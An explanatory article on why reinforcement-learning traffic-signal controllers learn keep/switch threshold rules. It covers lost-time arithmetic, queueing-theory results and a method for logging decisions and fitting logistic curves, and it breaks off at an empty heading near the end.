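# Threshold rules learned by traffic-signal controllers: why they arise and how to detect them

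## Traffic signals, learning controllers and the reported threshold

A traffic-signal controller sets which of several conflicting streams of vehicles may move and for how long. Most controllers follow timings or rules that an engineer wrote. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also built controllers with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical score called a reward for the results, and adjusts itself to score higher. Nobody writes the switching rule for such a controller, but it may still learn a simple one, such as keeping one lane green until a waiting lane is half full. A learned threshold is a value, such as half full in this example, at which the trained controller changes its action even though neither its reward nor its code states that value.

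### What the controller controls

A movement is one path through a junction, for example from north to south. A phase is a set of movements that do not conflict and so get green together. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* and draw an ordinary four-armed junction with eight phases. The simplest case has two phases, one for north–south traffic and one for east–west. The served lane is then the one with green, and the waiting lane is one with red.

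Definitions of a queue differ in which vehicles they include. The *Signal Timing Manual* (National Academies Press), a US handbook for signal engineers, usually includes slow vehicles joining the rear. SUMO-RL (*Traffic Signal*), a software library that connects learning programs to the traffic simulator SUMO, counts only vehicles moving slower than 0.1 metres per second. A threshold of "eight queued vehicles" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

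Occupancy has two meanings. Detector engineers use it for the share of time that a vehicle covers a detector, which is what the loop detector in SUMO's *Induction Loop Value Retrieval* returns. The lane-area detector in SUMO's *traci.lanearea* instead returns the share of space that vehicles cover. Here occupancy always means the share of a lane's observed storage that vehicles fill. A lane with room for twenty cars that holds ten has an occupancy of 50%, however long the cars have been there.

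When a signal changes phase, it shows yellow, then often red in all directions, and no lane moves traffic usefully during those seconds. This is called lost time, and the *Signal Timing Manual* also includes in it the seconds drivers need to get moving on a new green. If each change loses five seconds, a signal wastes a third of its time when its greens last ten seconds and a tenth when they last 45.

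Engineers also set a minimum and maximum length for the green light. The minimum keeps the light from changing before drivers can react. The *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older handbook from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), lists typical minimums of 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on fast main roads and 2 to 10 seconds on local streets. The maximum limits how long other drivers wait.

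Within those bounds, the controllers of most interest here choose only whether to keep the current phase or move to the next. Treca, Garbiso and Barth (2020), in *Guidelines for Action Space Definition in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems*, describe one that makes this choice every *n* seconds. They set the minimum green to 5 seconds, the maximum to 45 and the all-red change to 5, and found that decisions every 5 to 10 seconds worked well. A threshold is easy to define for such a keep/switch controller because its action can change in only one way. The bounds are set in the code, so a green that ends at exactly 45 seconds is not evidence that the controller learned anything.

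### How a controller learns from a reward

At each decision, the controller observes the state, which for Treca and colleagues consists of the current phase, how long it has run and a coarse measure of congestion in each direction. Its action is to keep the phase or switch it. The simulator then returns a number, called the reward.

A common reward is the change in cumulative waiting time between decisions. Treca and colleagues subtract the current total waiting time of vehicles on the approaches from the total at the previous decision, which is also the default in SUMO-RL's *Reward*. Suppose five seconds pass between decisions. Six vehicles stand at the red light, adding 30 seconds to the total, while three vehicles that had each waited 20 seconds leave through the green, removing 60. The total falls by 30 seconds, so the reward is +30. The calculation doesn't use queue length, share of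 a lane or any ratio.

A policy is a function from states to actions. Training searches for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards multiplied by successive powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Future rewards matter because switching the signal causes lost time immediately, while the benefit comes only when the other lane starts to move.

The action value Q(s, a) puts this into one number: the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, the method Treca and colleagues use, starts from arbitrary values and corrects them after every step:

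Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions *a′* available in *s′*, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. After training, the controller switches in any state where Q(s, switch) exceeds Q(s, keep). If the controller has a threshold, it lies where those two values are equal.

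Treca and colleagues keep their Q values in a table, which a person could read row by row. *Back to Basics* (Kanis, Samson and colleagues, 2021), a study from Amsterdam, instead uses a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. All of its several thousand weights can be inspected, but a rule such as "switch at eight cars" can't be read directly from them. Other methods choose actions without Q values. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a network that outputs a probability for each action, and limits how far the policy moves in one update. In a PPO controller, the boundary lies where keeping and switching are equally probable.

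### Rules that engineers wrote down

Hand-written controllers are useful company for a learned one, because anybody can look up what they do.

Actuated control, a common type of signal control, uses detectors in the road. Once the minimum green has run, a timer starts each time a vehicle leaves the detector, and the next vehicle resets it. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the passage time, while someone is waiting on a conflicting phase, the green ends. Engineers call this a gap-out. If vehicles keep coming, the green ends when it reaches its maximum length. FHWA cites research that found passage times of about 1 to 4 seconds to be efficient for detectors that register a vehicle's presence. Engineers aim for a passage time long enough to serve the whole moving queue but short enough that stragglers don't extend the green. In effect, the controller holds the green until the queue it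 is serving has cleared, using a threshold in seconds that engineers enter as a setting.

Self-organising traffic lights (SOTL) base their timing on the cars approaching the red light. Gershenson introduced the idea in *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights*, and Cools, Gershenson and D'Hooghe give the full rule in *Self-organizing Traffic Lights*. At each time step, the controller adds the number of cars approaching the red light to a counter. When the counter reaches a threshold θ, the lights change and the counter returns to zero. The controller delays the change if the green light has not yet lasted a minimum time, or if changing would cut off a small group of cars about to cross. In a simulation of a Brussels avenue with real traffic counts, this rule roughly halved average waiting time compared with the city's fixed "green wave" timing.

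The SOTL counter adds up waiting cars over time, so θ is not a queue length. With θ at 100 and one-second steps, ten waiting cars trigger a change after ten seconds, and two cars trigger one after fifty. *Self-organizing traffic lights at multiple-street intersections* (Gershenson and Rosenblueth, 2011) describes a later version that also switches the light for a waiting car as soon as no car is approaching the green. The label "SOTL" needs checking, because Kanis and colleagues warn that a widely used baseline with that name resembles a different cut-off method more than it resembles Gershenson's.

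MaxPressure compares phases instead of waiting for a queue to reach a fixed number of cars. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. For each movement, the controller subtracts the downstream queues from the upstream queue, weighting each downstream queue by the share of traffic that turns into it. It multiplies each difference by the rate at which that movement can discharge, adds up the results for each phase, and gives green to the phase with the largest total. If two movements discharge at the same rate, ten cars waiting to enter an empty road get priority over twelve waiting to enter a road that already holds four, because the differences are ten and eight.

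MaxPressure is attractive because, in the queueing model that Pravin Varaiya used in 2013, it provably keeps average queues bounded under any demand that signals could serve. The proof assumes that queues take up no space on the road. Al Asif and colleagues also stress that real signals lose time at every switch, unlike the radio networks where the method began. At a two-phase junction with empty exits and equal discharge rates, MaxPressure serves the longer queue, so it switches when the ratio of the served queue to the waiting queue drops below 1.

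### The reported ratio

*Engineering a Self-Learning Traffic Grid with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a developer's project write-up, describes a ratio of the same form, with a learned number in place of the 1. The developer built a small simulator in which cars accelerate and brake gradually, and trained a PPO controller first on one junction, then on two junctions 200 metres apart, and finally on a 2×2 grid for 200,000 time steps. The developer reports that on the grid, the controller held a phase until the ratio q_green/q_red "dropped below a learned threshold β".

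The controller at each junction chooses whether to keep the current phase or switch. It observes the current phase and four queue lengths, one per compass direction. Each switch adds 5 seconds of lost time, made up of 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of all-red. The reward rises with each vehicle that exits and falls with queues, the accumulated delay of individual vehicles and switching. The developer says the queue penalty grows with the square of the queue, but the printed formula shows a plain sum. The developer gives no weights for any of the terms. A heavier switching penalty would presumably favour longer greens, so the developer influenced β, whatever its value was, without choosing it directly.

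The controller does not observe how long a phase has run or how long anyone has waited. If it sometimes keeps and sometimes switches the same phase, the difference has to come from the queues or from chance, since PPO can sample its actions. Some boundary among the queue lengths is therefore almost inevitable. The claim that this boundary is a constant ratio is more interesting, but there is very little evidence for it. The developer gives no value for β, no plot of decisions against the two queues, and no test in which someone changed the ratio and observed the signal's response.

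The write-up reports only traffic measurements. Across 100 runs, the average wait fell from 6.5 seconds under a fixed 60-second cycle to 0.3 seconds under the learned controller. Many switching rules could produce an improvement like that.

Other passages in the same write-up fit the ratio rule poorly. For the single junction, the developer describes a controller that switches "immediately when a platoon clears", a platoon being a group of vehicles travelling together. This rule depends only on the served lane. It agrees with the ratio rule once that lane is empty and somebody is waiting, because the ratio is then zero and below any positive β. But with a long enough queue on red, the ratio rule would switch before the platoon had cleared. For the grid under very heavy traffic, the developer reports that the controller held cars at the edge to keep the inner roads moving, whereas a junction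 that followed a fixed ratio would let the long outer queue in.

The developer also clips each queue at a maximum, so 20 cars and 50 cars can produce the same observation. When both queues are past that maximum, the observed ratio is 1 whatever the true ratio is. It is also not entirely clear what the network receives. The developer describes the observation as twenty numbers, which would fit four junctions with five numbers each, and later mentions that one central policy runs the grid. If that policy receives the numbers for all four junctions, a junction's light could depend on its neighbours' queues, which a single ratio would leave out.

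The developer may have been right, but β is best treated as a hypothesis from someone who watched the simulation.

### Three rules that sound alike

The description "it holds green until a threshold" fits at least three rules. Under a served-lane rule, the controller switches when the served queue drains to a set level. If that level is zero, the rule is called exhaustive service. Under a waiting-lane rule, the controller switches when the waiting queue fills to a set level, such as half the lane. Under a ratio rule, it switches when the served queue divided by the waiting queue falls below a set value.

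A controller might, for example, switch when the served lane has 2 or fewer vehicles, when the waiting lane has 10 or more, or when the ratio of the two counts is below 0.5.

| Served queue | Waiting queue | Served-lane rule | Waiting-lane rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | switch | keep | keep |
| 12 | 10 | keep | switch | keep |
| 4 | 9 | keep | keep | switch |
| 1 | 12 | switch | switch | switch |

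The switching curve is the boundary between keeping the current phase and switching, drawn on a chart with the served queue on the horizontal axis and the waiting queue on the vertical axis. A served-lane rule gives a vertical line, a waiting-lane rule a horizontal one, and a ratio rule a sloping line through the origin.

Ordinary traffic hides these differences because one lane fills while the other drains, so all three quantities change together. Suppose the served queue starts at 10 cars and shrinks by one every two seconds, while the waiting queue starts empty and grows by one every four. After 16 seconds, 2 cars remain in the served lane and 4 are in the waiting lane. An observer who sees the light change at this point in every cycle can report a served-lane threshold of 2, a waiting-lane threshold of 4 or a served-to-waiting ratio of one half, and every recorded switch will fit all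 three. The rule matters in practice when traffic is unusual. If the main road has a steady stream and the side road has one car, any of the three rules may leave that car waiting until the maximum green, if there is one. The ratio rule can fail here because the ratio stays high when only one car is waiting.

### Behaviour and computation

Even if the ratio were well supported, the claim "The controller switches when the ratio falls below β" would be ambiguous. It may describe the controller's behaviour, meaning that across the states that matter, the action changes where the ratio crosses β. It may also mean that the network computes the ratio internally and compares it with a stored number.

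A controller can behave as if it compares the ratio of the queues with a threshold without representing that ratio internally. When the red queue is not empty, q_green/q_red < β is the same condition as q_green − β·q_red < 0. The second form requires only a weighted sum and a check of its sign, and neural networks are built from weighted sums. A network could therefore follow the ratio rule perfectly while β exists only as the relative size of two weights, or of many weights acting together. It could also combine several cruder rules whose joint boundary is close to the line q_green = β·q_red for the queues that occurred in training but bends away from it elsewhere.

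The developer's statement that the agent "effectively learned a switching threshold function" is consistent with either claim. Records of what the light did in different states provide evidence about the first, but testing the second requires examining the network and changing its internals.

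## Why a reward for short waits can produce a threshold

The lost time at a change of phase is the same whether one car or ten are waiting at the red light, so letting a few cars collect before changing can reduce total waiting. A controller trained only to reduce waiting may therefore learn to hold the green until the waiting queue reaches a certain size. Some arithmetic gives a rough estimate of that size before anyone examines the controller.

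### Where the two action values cross

A Q-learning controller switches the light when D = Q(s, switch) − Q(s, keep) is positive. Suppose the served lane is empty and only the number of cars at the red light varies. If no cars are waiting there, switching only wastes time, so D is negative. Each additional waiting car makes switching more worthwhile, so D rises. The threshold is the queue length at which D changes from negative to positive.

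D may rise very gradually, but the controller acts only on its sign, so its behaviour changes abruptly where D crosses zero. A sharp boundary in the behaviour is therefore not evidence that the network contains a sharp rule or a stored number. A PPO controller that samples its actions will instead have a band of queue lengths in which it sometimes keeps the current phase and sometimes switches.

A single threshold also requires D to cross zero only once. More cars at red should normally favour switching, but training does not force the learned estimate of D to rise with each added car. A poorly trained network could switch at four cars, keep the current phase at five and switch again at six.

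### A worked example

A busy main road, A, meets a quiet side road, B. Cars arrive on the side road at a rate of λB per second, and the signal gives them a green light once every T seconds. The calculation treats traffic as a fluid, so cars arrive in a smooth stream and a queue can contain a fraction of a car. It measures delay in vehicle-seconds, where one vehicle-second is one vehicle waiting for one second.

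Each interruption costs the main road K vehicle-seconds, or K/T per second when spread over the whole interval. Cars on the side road wait between zero and T seconds, so the average wait is T/2, and λB of them arrive each second. The total cost per second is roughly:

average cost = K/T + λB·T/2

Frequent switching makes the first term large and rare switching makes the second term large. Setting the derivative, −K/T² + λB/2, to zero gives the best interval, T*, and the number of cars on the side road when its turn comes, b*:

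T* = √(2K/λB)

b* = λB·T* = √(2KλB)

Stock managers use the same square root to decide how much to order when every delivery has a fixed charge and every stored item costs money to keep. The interruption corresponds to the delivery charge, and the waiting cars correspond to the stored items.

K depends on how long the main road stops. Suppose it stops for R seconds, while cars arrive at a rate of λA and can discharge at a rate of s once the light is green. By the end of the stop, λA·R cars are queueing. The queue then shrinks by s − λA cars per second. Plotted against time, its length forms a triangle with height λA·R and base R·s/(s − λA), and the area of the triangle is the delay:

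K = λA·R²·s / (2(s − λA))

Let λA be 0.2, s be 0.5 and λB be 0.05 vehicles per second (720, 1,800 and 180 vehicles per hour). Suppose a stop lasts 14 seconds, made up of two 5-second changes and 4 seconds of green for the side road. K is then about 33 vehicle-seconds, the best interval is 36 seconds, and b* is about 1.8 vehicles. If each change takes 10 seconds instead, the stop lasts 24 seconds, K rises to 96 vehicle-seconds, the best interval rises to 62 seconds, and b* rises to about 3.1 vehicles. The value of b* follows from the traffic and the lost time, and is not written into the reward.

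The same model gives values for D. Holding the main green for one more second adds one vehicle-second of delay for every car at red. It also postpones all later delay by a second, which saves one second's worth of delay at the long-run average rate. At the best interval this rate happens to equal b*, or 1.8 vehicle-seconds per second, so holding is worthwhile while fewer than 1.8 cars are waiting. The table below assumes a 14-second stop, an empty main-road queue and a controller that decides every 5 seconds and acts optimally afterwards.

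| Cars at red | D (vehicle-seconds saved by switching now) | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −33 | keep |
| 1 | −6.5 | keep |
| 2 | +1.6 | switch |
| 3 | +6.6 | switch |
| 4 | +11.6 | switch |

At two cars the advantage of switching is only 1.6 vehicle-seconds, so a small error in the learned values would make the controller wait for a third car. Switching at three cars instead of 1.8 adds only about 13% to the average delay, and with the 24-second stop, any threshold from two to four cars comes within 10% of the best. Random variation in traffic can easily hide differences this small during training. The calculation is therefore better at predicting a range of thresholds than a single value, and two training runs that perform equally well may end with different thresholds.

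### How far to trust the estimate

The largest error comes from treating R as fixed. The side road needs a longer green when more cars have collected, so only the lost time, 10 of the 14 seconds, is fixed. If R is instead the lost time plus the green needed to clear the side road, the best queue at the start of that green falls from 1.8 to about 1.2 vehicles. With 20 seconds of lost time, it falls from 3.1 to about 2.4. Using the threshold of 1.8 instead of 1.2 would add only about 7% to the total delay.

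In the fuller calculation, the threshold is proportional to the lost time. If lost time explains a learned threshold, retraining with twice the lost time should therefore roughly double the threshold. Checking for this change is a better test than checking the threshold's level.

Helbing and Mazloumian (2009), in *Operation Regimes and Slower-is-Faster-Effect in the Control of Traffic Intersections*, analysed a similar fluid model with two alternating phases, constant arrivals and lost time at each change. They chose the length of one green at a time to minimise the average delay over that green and the lost time before and after it. Depending on the traffic, the best choice was to give a road no green, to end its green when the queue cleared, or to extend the green beyond that point. They call the last case a "slower-is-faster effect" because switching later lets enough cars gather on the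 other road to use its green efficiently.

The rates in the worked example belong to this last case. With 10 seconds of lost time per cycle, Helbing and Mazloumian's equations give the main road a green of about 22 seconds, although its queue clears in 9. The side road then has about 1.6 cars when its green begins. Their method looks only one phase ahead, and they show that planning several phases together works better. Still, all three calculations put the threshold between one and two cars.

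Helbing and Mazloumian also found that when the signal served both roads in a settled cycle, one road received extra green while the other received just enough to clear its queue. A controller that learned this schedule would have a waiting-lane threshold in one phase and a served-lane rule in the other. Someone who pooled the decisions from both phases could easily miss both rules.

The waiting-lane threshold matters only while the side road is quiet enough. Solms (2021), in *Solving the Non-Preemptive Two Queue Polling Model with Generally Distributed Service*, gives a test from earlier work on fluid queues for when it pays to stay at a cleared queue. Let ρ be a road's arrival rate divided by its discharge rate. When every car counts equally, the test for holding the main green reduces to:

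λA(1 − ρA − 2ρB) > λB(1 − ρB)

In the example, the left side of the inequality is 0.08 and the right side is 0.045, so holding is the better choice. If side-road traffic grows from 180 to about 260 vehicles per hour, the inequality fails. Enough cars are then already waiting on the side road when the main queue clears, and the signal should switch at once. With the same reward, the controller would now always empty the queue it is serving and never seem to wait for the other one to grow.

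A different reward can also change the form of the rule. The worked example charges every waiting car the same amount per second. The common reward based on the change in cumulative waiting time does not. Let W₀ be the accumulated waiting time of all cars now on the approaches, and W₁, W₂ and so on the totals at the following decisions. The discounted sum of the rewards is:

(W₀ − W₁) + γ(W₁ − W₂) + γ²(W₂ − W₃) + … = W₀ − (1 − γ)(W₁ + γW₂ + γ²W₃ + …)

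W₀ is already fixed when the controller decides, so only the last bracket matters. In it, a car that has waited 40 seconds counts four times as much as a car that has waited 10, so the total penalty for a wait grows with the square of its length. This favours shorter and more frequent interruptions. With γ close to 1 and a 14-second stop, the best interval falls to about 21 seconds, less than the 23 seconds the main road needs to stop and then clear its queue. The controller should therefore switch as soon as the main queue clears, and in this example it gains nothing from learning a waiting-lane threshold.

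If the penalty is the square of each queue length, removing one car from a queue of nine lowers it by 17, and removing one from a queue of three lowers it by 5. The value of a green therefore depends on how the two queues compare. This makes a ratio rule, like the one reported for the 2×2 grid, more plausible than it would be under a plain sum of the queues. The ratio would probably not be constant, because the lost time matters less when both queues are long.

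### Exact results for two queues

Queueing theorists study this problem as a polling model, in which one server attends several queues in turn. The green light is the server and the cars are the customers. Moving between queues may take time, cost money or both. Unlike the fluid calculation, most of these models have Poisson arrivals, meaning that customers arrive independently at random moments, at a constant average rate.

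The result closest to the signal problem dates from 1987. As Solms recounts, Hofri and Ross studied two queues with a setup time for each switch between them. They proved that the best policy serves a queue until it is empty, then idles there until the other queue passes a threshold. Each queue has its own threshold. At a junction, idling would mean keeping the light green with no queue, although a car that arrived during that time would cross without stopping.

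This policy moves the server only when a served-lane condition and a waiting-lane condition both hold, so it is not one of the three simple rules (served-lane, waiting-lane or ratio). On the switching-curve chart, all the switching states lie above the threshold on the left edge, where the served queue is zero. A ratio rule cannot reproduce this, because when the served lane is empty it would switch for the first car to arrive.

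Older work considers a single queue whose server costs money to start. Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Optimal Switching On and Off the Entire Service Capacity*, trace this work back about fifty years to Yadin and Naor. Heyman later showed that, with one server and Poisson arrivals, the best rule, called an N-policy, is to start the server when N customers are waiting and stop it when none are left. The side road viewed alone resembles this queue, and interrupting the main road corresponds to the start-up cost.

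A server can also act on quantities other than the number of customers. Teghem's *Optimal Control of Queues* covers D-policies, in which the server starts when the waiting work reaches a set amount, and T-policies, in which it starts after a set time. With perfectly steady arrivals these rules are equivalent, so "switch after 36 seconds" and "switch at 1.8 cars" produce the same behaviour in the worked example. If a controller observes both the queue and the time since the last change, only irregular traffic can show which one it uses.

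Thresholds are common enough in this field that *An Overview for Markov Decision Processes in Queues and Networks* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives threshold control its own category. But the best policy isn't always that simple. *Assigning a single server to inhomogeneous queues with switching costs* (Koole, 1997) studies two queues that differ in how much it helps to serve them. Theorists measure this by μc, the rate at which the server completes customers multiplied by the cost of keeping one waiting for a unit of time. If all cars count equally, the road that discharges faster has the higher μc, so a two-lane road would rank above a one-lane road.

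Koole's model has Poisson arrivals, exponentially distributed service times and a penalty for each switch instead of lost time. The server may interrupt a service. Boxma and Down (1997) report in *Dynamic server assignment in a two-queue model* that Koole used dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The calculation covered every combination of queue lengths up to a limit.

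The resulting switching curve had no simple formula, but a threshold rule came close to it. Under that rule, the server empties the queue with the higher μc before leaving it, but leaves the other queue early if the higher-μc queue exceeds a threshold. Solms adds that Koole's curve becomes constant beyond a certain queue length. A controller that had learned this optimum perfectly would therefore match a single-threshold rule in most states but depart from it near the bend in the curve, and those departures would not be training errors.

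Boxma and Down analysed the threshold rule, and one of their tables shows why lost time matters so much. The table describes a system in which switching takes no time and incurs no penalty. One customer arrives at each queue per unit of time, and serving a customer takes a third of a unit on average. Customers in queue 1 have priority once their number reaches the threshold.

| Threshold for queue 1 | Mean number in queue 1 | Mean number in queue 2 | Total |
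|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Raising the threshold moves waiting from queue 2 to queue 1 without changing the total. A reward for low total waiting would therefore give every threshold in the table the same score, and training would not favor any of them. Lost time makes the scores differ, because frequent switching then uses up capacity. If a controller trained without any lost time or switching penalty still has a firm threshold, something else must have caused it.

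These results all describe the best policy in a model. Reinforcement learning may not find that policy, and the worked example shows that a controller can miss the ideal threshold by a car or more and lose very little reward.

### Where real junctions differ

The proofs generally let queues grow without limit, whereas a real lane fills up and can block the junction behind it. Always serving the queue with the highest μc is optimal when switching carries no penalty, but Solms notes that this no longer holds when queues have limited room. *Optimal steady-state and transient trajectories of multi-queue switching servers* (2016) includes queue limits in a fluid model of two queues, along with setup times and bounds on cycle time and service time, such as a minimum green. The method finds the best repeating schedule for a given cycle time and then compares cycle times.

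Limited lane space matters for a rule such as "hold the green until the waiting lane is half full". In a lane with room for 20 cars, that threshold is 10. At the arrival rates in the worked example, a b* of 10 would need a K of 1,000 vehicle-seconds, and the main road would have to stop for about 77 seconds at each interruption. Ordinary lost time cannot explain a threshold that high with so little side traffic. The controller might have learned to keep the lane from overflowing, or the reward might contain a heavy switching penalty. Retraining with a lane twice as long would help to distinguish these explanations. The threshold should stay at 10 cars, now a quarter of the lane, if it comes from the switching penalty, but rise with the length of the lane if it comes from the risk of overflow.

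Real cars also don't arrive independently. The signal upstream releases them in platoons, so the current queues leave out important information about arrivals in the next half-minute. If a controller can observe a platoon approaching the green, it may hold the green even when the side queue would otherwise have triggered a switch. Helbing and Mazloumian suggest adding a penalty for stopping newly arriving vehicles, which would have the same effect. A chart of only the two queues would then show a blurred boundary between holding and switching, even if the controller followed an exact rule.

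With more than two phases, the controller must also choose which phase to serve next, or follow a fixed order. Solms describes one complete result for any number of queues, by Liu, Nain and Towsley in 1992. The server empties its current queue, then moves to the one likely to be longest, and stays where it is if the whole system is empty. This policy minimises total unfinished work, but the proof requires all the queues to be statistically identical, and those of a main road, several side roads and a turning lane are far from identical. If the controller can only keep the current phase or move to the next, leaving the main road may also commit it to several other phases before it can return, which raises both K and the threshold.

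### Other sources of a threshold

A learned threshold near the predicted level is some evidence for the lost-time explanation, but other features of a controller or its training can also produce a threshold. Each suggests a possible change to make before retraining.

Some rewards include a **switching penalty**, a fixed amount P subtracted for each change of phase. *Stochastic scheduling of parallel queues with set-up costs* (1995) treats a case in which switching takes no time but is penalized. In the worked example, the signal changes twice per interval, so K becomes K + 2P. A penalty equal to 50 vehicle-seconds would raise b* from 1.8 to about 3.6 cars. Retraining with P set to zero should lower the threshold to the level explained by lost time. If the simulator has no lost time either, the threshold should no longer have a definite value.

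Suppose the main road has a minimum green of 40 seconds. With 10 seconds of lost time, the side road is red for at least 50 seconds, and about 2.5 cars collect there. A controller that would otherwise switch at 1.2 or 1.8 cars will switch as soon as the minimum green ends, and the queue at that moment will look like a learned threshold of 2.5 cars. Cutting the minimum to 5 seconds should lower this apparent threshold, but it should have no effect if the controller had actually learned to switch at 2.5 cars.

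A detector that covers only the half of the lane nearest the stop line gives its highest reading when the lane is half full. If the best threshold is beyond the detector's range, the highest threshold the controller can use is half a lane. An observer would then report a half-full rule that results from the detector's limited range. Retraining with a detector that covers the whole lane should raise this threshold but should not move one that was well inside the old range.

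A controller that decides every 30 seconds cannot switch at the moment a queue reaches its threshold. If 0.1 vehicles arrive per second, three more can join before the next decision, so a controller with a threshold of two cars may switch at any queue length from two to five. Averaging the queue lengths at which the light changed will therefore overestimate the threshold. With decisions every 5 seconds, the same traffic adds at most half a car, so retraining at that interval should narrow the range of queue lengths at which the light changes and lower their average.

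A low discount factor γ shrinks the later benefit of a switch more than the immediate delay it causes. With decisions every 5 seconds and γ at 0.9, a reward one minute away counts for 28% of an immediate one. At 0.99 it counts for 89%. Feinberg and Zhang studied a system with an unlimited number of servers that start together. Among policies that never turn the system off again, they found that the number of customers needed to start it rises as discounting gets steeper. Their model isn't a traffic signal, but the same trade-off suggests that a larger γ would lower the threshold for interrupting the main road. If a threshold barely moves when γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, it probably has little to do with discounting.

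A controller that looks only a short way ahead can even stop serving one road. Helbing and Mazloumian's one-phase method can give permanent green to a main road with three times the side road's discharge capacity, even at some traffic levels where the junction could serve both roads. No queue on the side road, however long, then triggers a switch. The signal serves the side road again if the method optimises several phases together, or if the objective counts queue length per lane instead of total delay.

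A threshold can arise because training left some states poorly explored. If training rarely produced more than eight cars on the side road, the learned values beyond eight are mostly guesses. In a Q table, an unvisited state keeps its starting values. When these are equal, many programs choose the first action in the list, so the controller may keep the green in all such states for no reason connected with traffic. A neural network extrapolates from the states it met in training, and its boundary in unvisited states can depend on the random numbers used to start training. Retraining from several random seeds is a simple check. Starting some training episodes with long queues is a better one, because it gives the controller experience of the missing states. If the boundary only reflected missing experience, it should then shift or disappear.

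## Recording a controller's decisions and charting when it switches

Lost time gives a rough prediction of where a threshold should lie. The simplest way to find where a particular controller actually switches is to run it, record its observation and action at every decision, and plot the actions against the observations. This method doesn't require examining the network's internals.

A training reward curve cannot replace such a record, because policies that switch differently can earn the same reward. *IntelliLight* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which cars arrive only on the north–south road, and only during the first 80 seconds of every 120. One policy gives that road 80 seconds of green and then 40 seconds of red, while another gives it the same 80 seconds of green and then changes the light every 10 seconds until the cars return. No car waits under either policy,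 so a reward for short waits scores them equally, although engineers would prefer the first. The reward that Wei and colleagues used for training also includes a penalty for switching, which would distinguish these two policies but not two that switch equally often for different reasons.

### What to record

Learning and random exploration should be off during the recording. The IntelliLight controller takes a random action at 5% of its decisions. With two actions, half of those match the policy's choice by chance, so about 2.5% of the recorded actions would differ from it and blur any boundary.

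Each decision gets one row in the log, whether the controller keeps or switches. A list of phase changes alone is not enough, because the decisions to keep show where the threshold has not yet been reached. A useful row contains:

- the complete input, exactly as the network received it
- the true queues and occupancies behind that input
- the current phase and how long it has run
- the two Q values, or the probability of switching
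- the action the controller chose and the action the signal carried out
- the run and its random seed.

The true queues matter because the input may be clipped or incomplete. *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection* (2021) describes a controller that detects only vehicles with a radio connection. After watching it in SUMO, the researchers judged that it had learned that phase changes waste time, and that it held its greens to avoid them without starving the quieter lanes. When fewer than 20% of vehicles had the radio, it held each phase so long that the junction locked up. A threshold would explain this, because a controller that waits for two detected cars waits on average for ten real ones at 20% detection and for forty at 5%. On a chart of the real queue alone, the rule would appear to have changed.

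The chosen action and the executed action differ whenever a safety limit intervenes. In *Using Reinforcement Learning with Partial Vehicle Detection for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (2018), the signal keeps its phase until the minimum time has passed and changes it at the maximum time, whatever the network chooses. An analyst should remove rows from both situations before estimating a threshold. Replacing the executed action with the chosen one doesn't make these rows usable. During the minimum green, both choices have the same result, so training gives the network no reason to prefer either, and its choice may be arbitrary. The remaining rows are the free decisions, where the controller could have either kept or changed the phase.

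### Estimating the threshold

The first chart shows the share of free decisions at which the controller switched, for each level of waiting-lane occupancy. Suppose that a lane has room for 20 cars, that one car joins it between decisions, and that the log covers 400 red periods. An invented log might look like this:

| Cars waiting | Occupancy | Free decisions | Switches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
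| 6 | 30% | 400 | 5 | 1% |
| 7 | 35% | 395 | 14 | 4% |
| 8 | 40% | 381 | 38 | 10% |
| 9 | 45% | 343 | 86 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | 257 | 128 | 50% |
| 11 | 55% | 129 | 97 | 75% |
| 12 | 60% | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| 13 | 65% | 3 | 3 | 100% |

An S-shaped curve called a logistic function summarises these shares in two numbers:

P(switch) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(b − τ)))

Here *b* is the waiting lane's occupancy in per cent. When *b* equals τ, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half, so τ is the threshold. The threshold's sharpness is *k*. The probability climbs from 10% to 90% over a range of about 4.4/*k*, so a larger *k* means a more abrupt change. In the table, τ is 50% and *k* is about 0.22 per percentage point, so the climb takes about 20 percentage points, or four cars.

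Logistic regression finds the values of k and τ that make the recorded actions most probable. Most packages print an intercept and a slope instead. The slope is k, and τ is minus the intercept divided by the slope. Neighbouring decisions in the same red period resemble one another, so resampling single rows would make the error margin on τ look too small. The margin should come from resampling whole runs.

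The meaning of k depends on the controller. A PPO network with two actions usually scores each one and applies this same logistic function to the difference between the scores. If that difference rises linearly with occupancy, k is its slope, and a low k may only mean that the policy often samples the less likely action. A Q-learning controller with exploration off always chooses the same action for the same complete input, so if its curve rises gradually, some other input must be moving the boundary, such as the served queue or an approaching platoon. If its threshold is perfectly sharp, no finite k fits best and the software may report an error. The threshold can then only be reported as an interval, such as 45% to 50% if the controller kept the current phase at every occupancy up to 45% and switched at every one from 50%.

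It helps to check the raw shares before trusting the curve. A logistic function can only rise or fall, so a controller whose action flips back and forth as the queue grows would still get a τ. It also helps to fit each phase separately, since a controller may use different rules to end the green on the main road and on the side road.

The procedure can first be tested on a controller whose threshold is known. For example, one of Wei and colleagues' baselines switches the signal when the number of waiting cars exceeds a hand-tuned threshold. If the procedure doesn't recover that number, there is an error in the logging or the fitting.

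### Both queues on one chart

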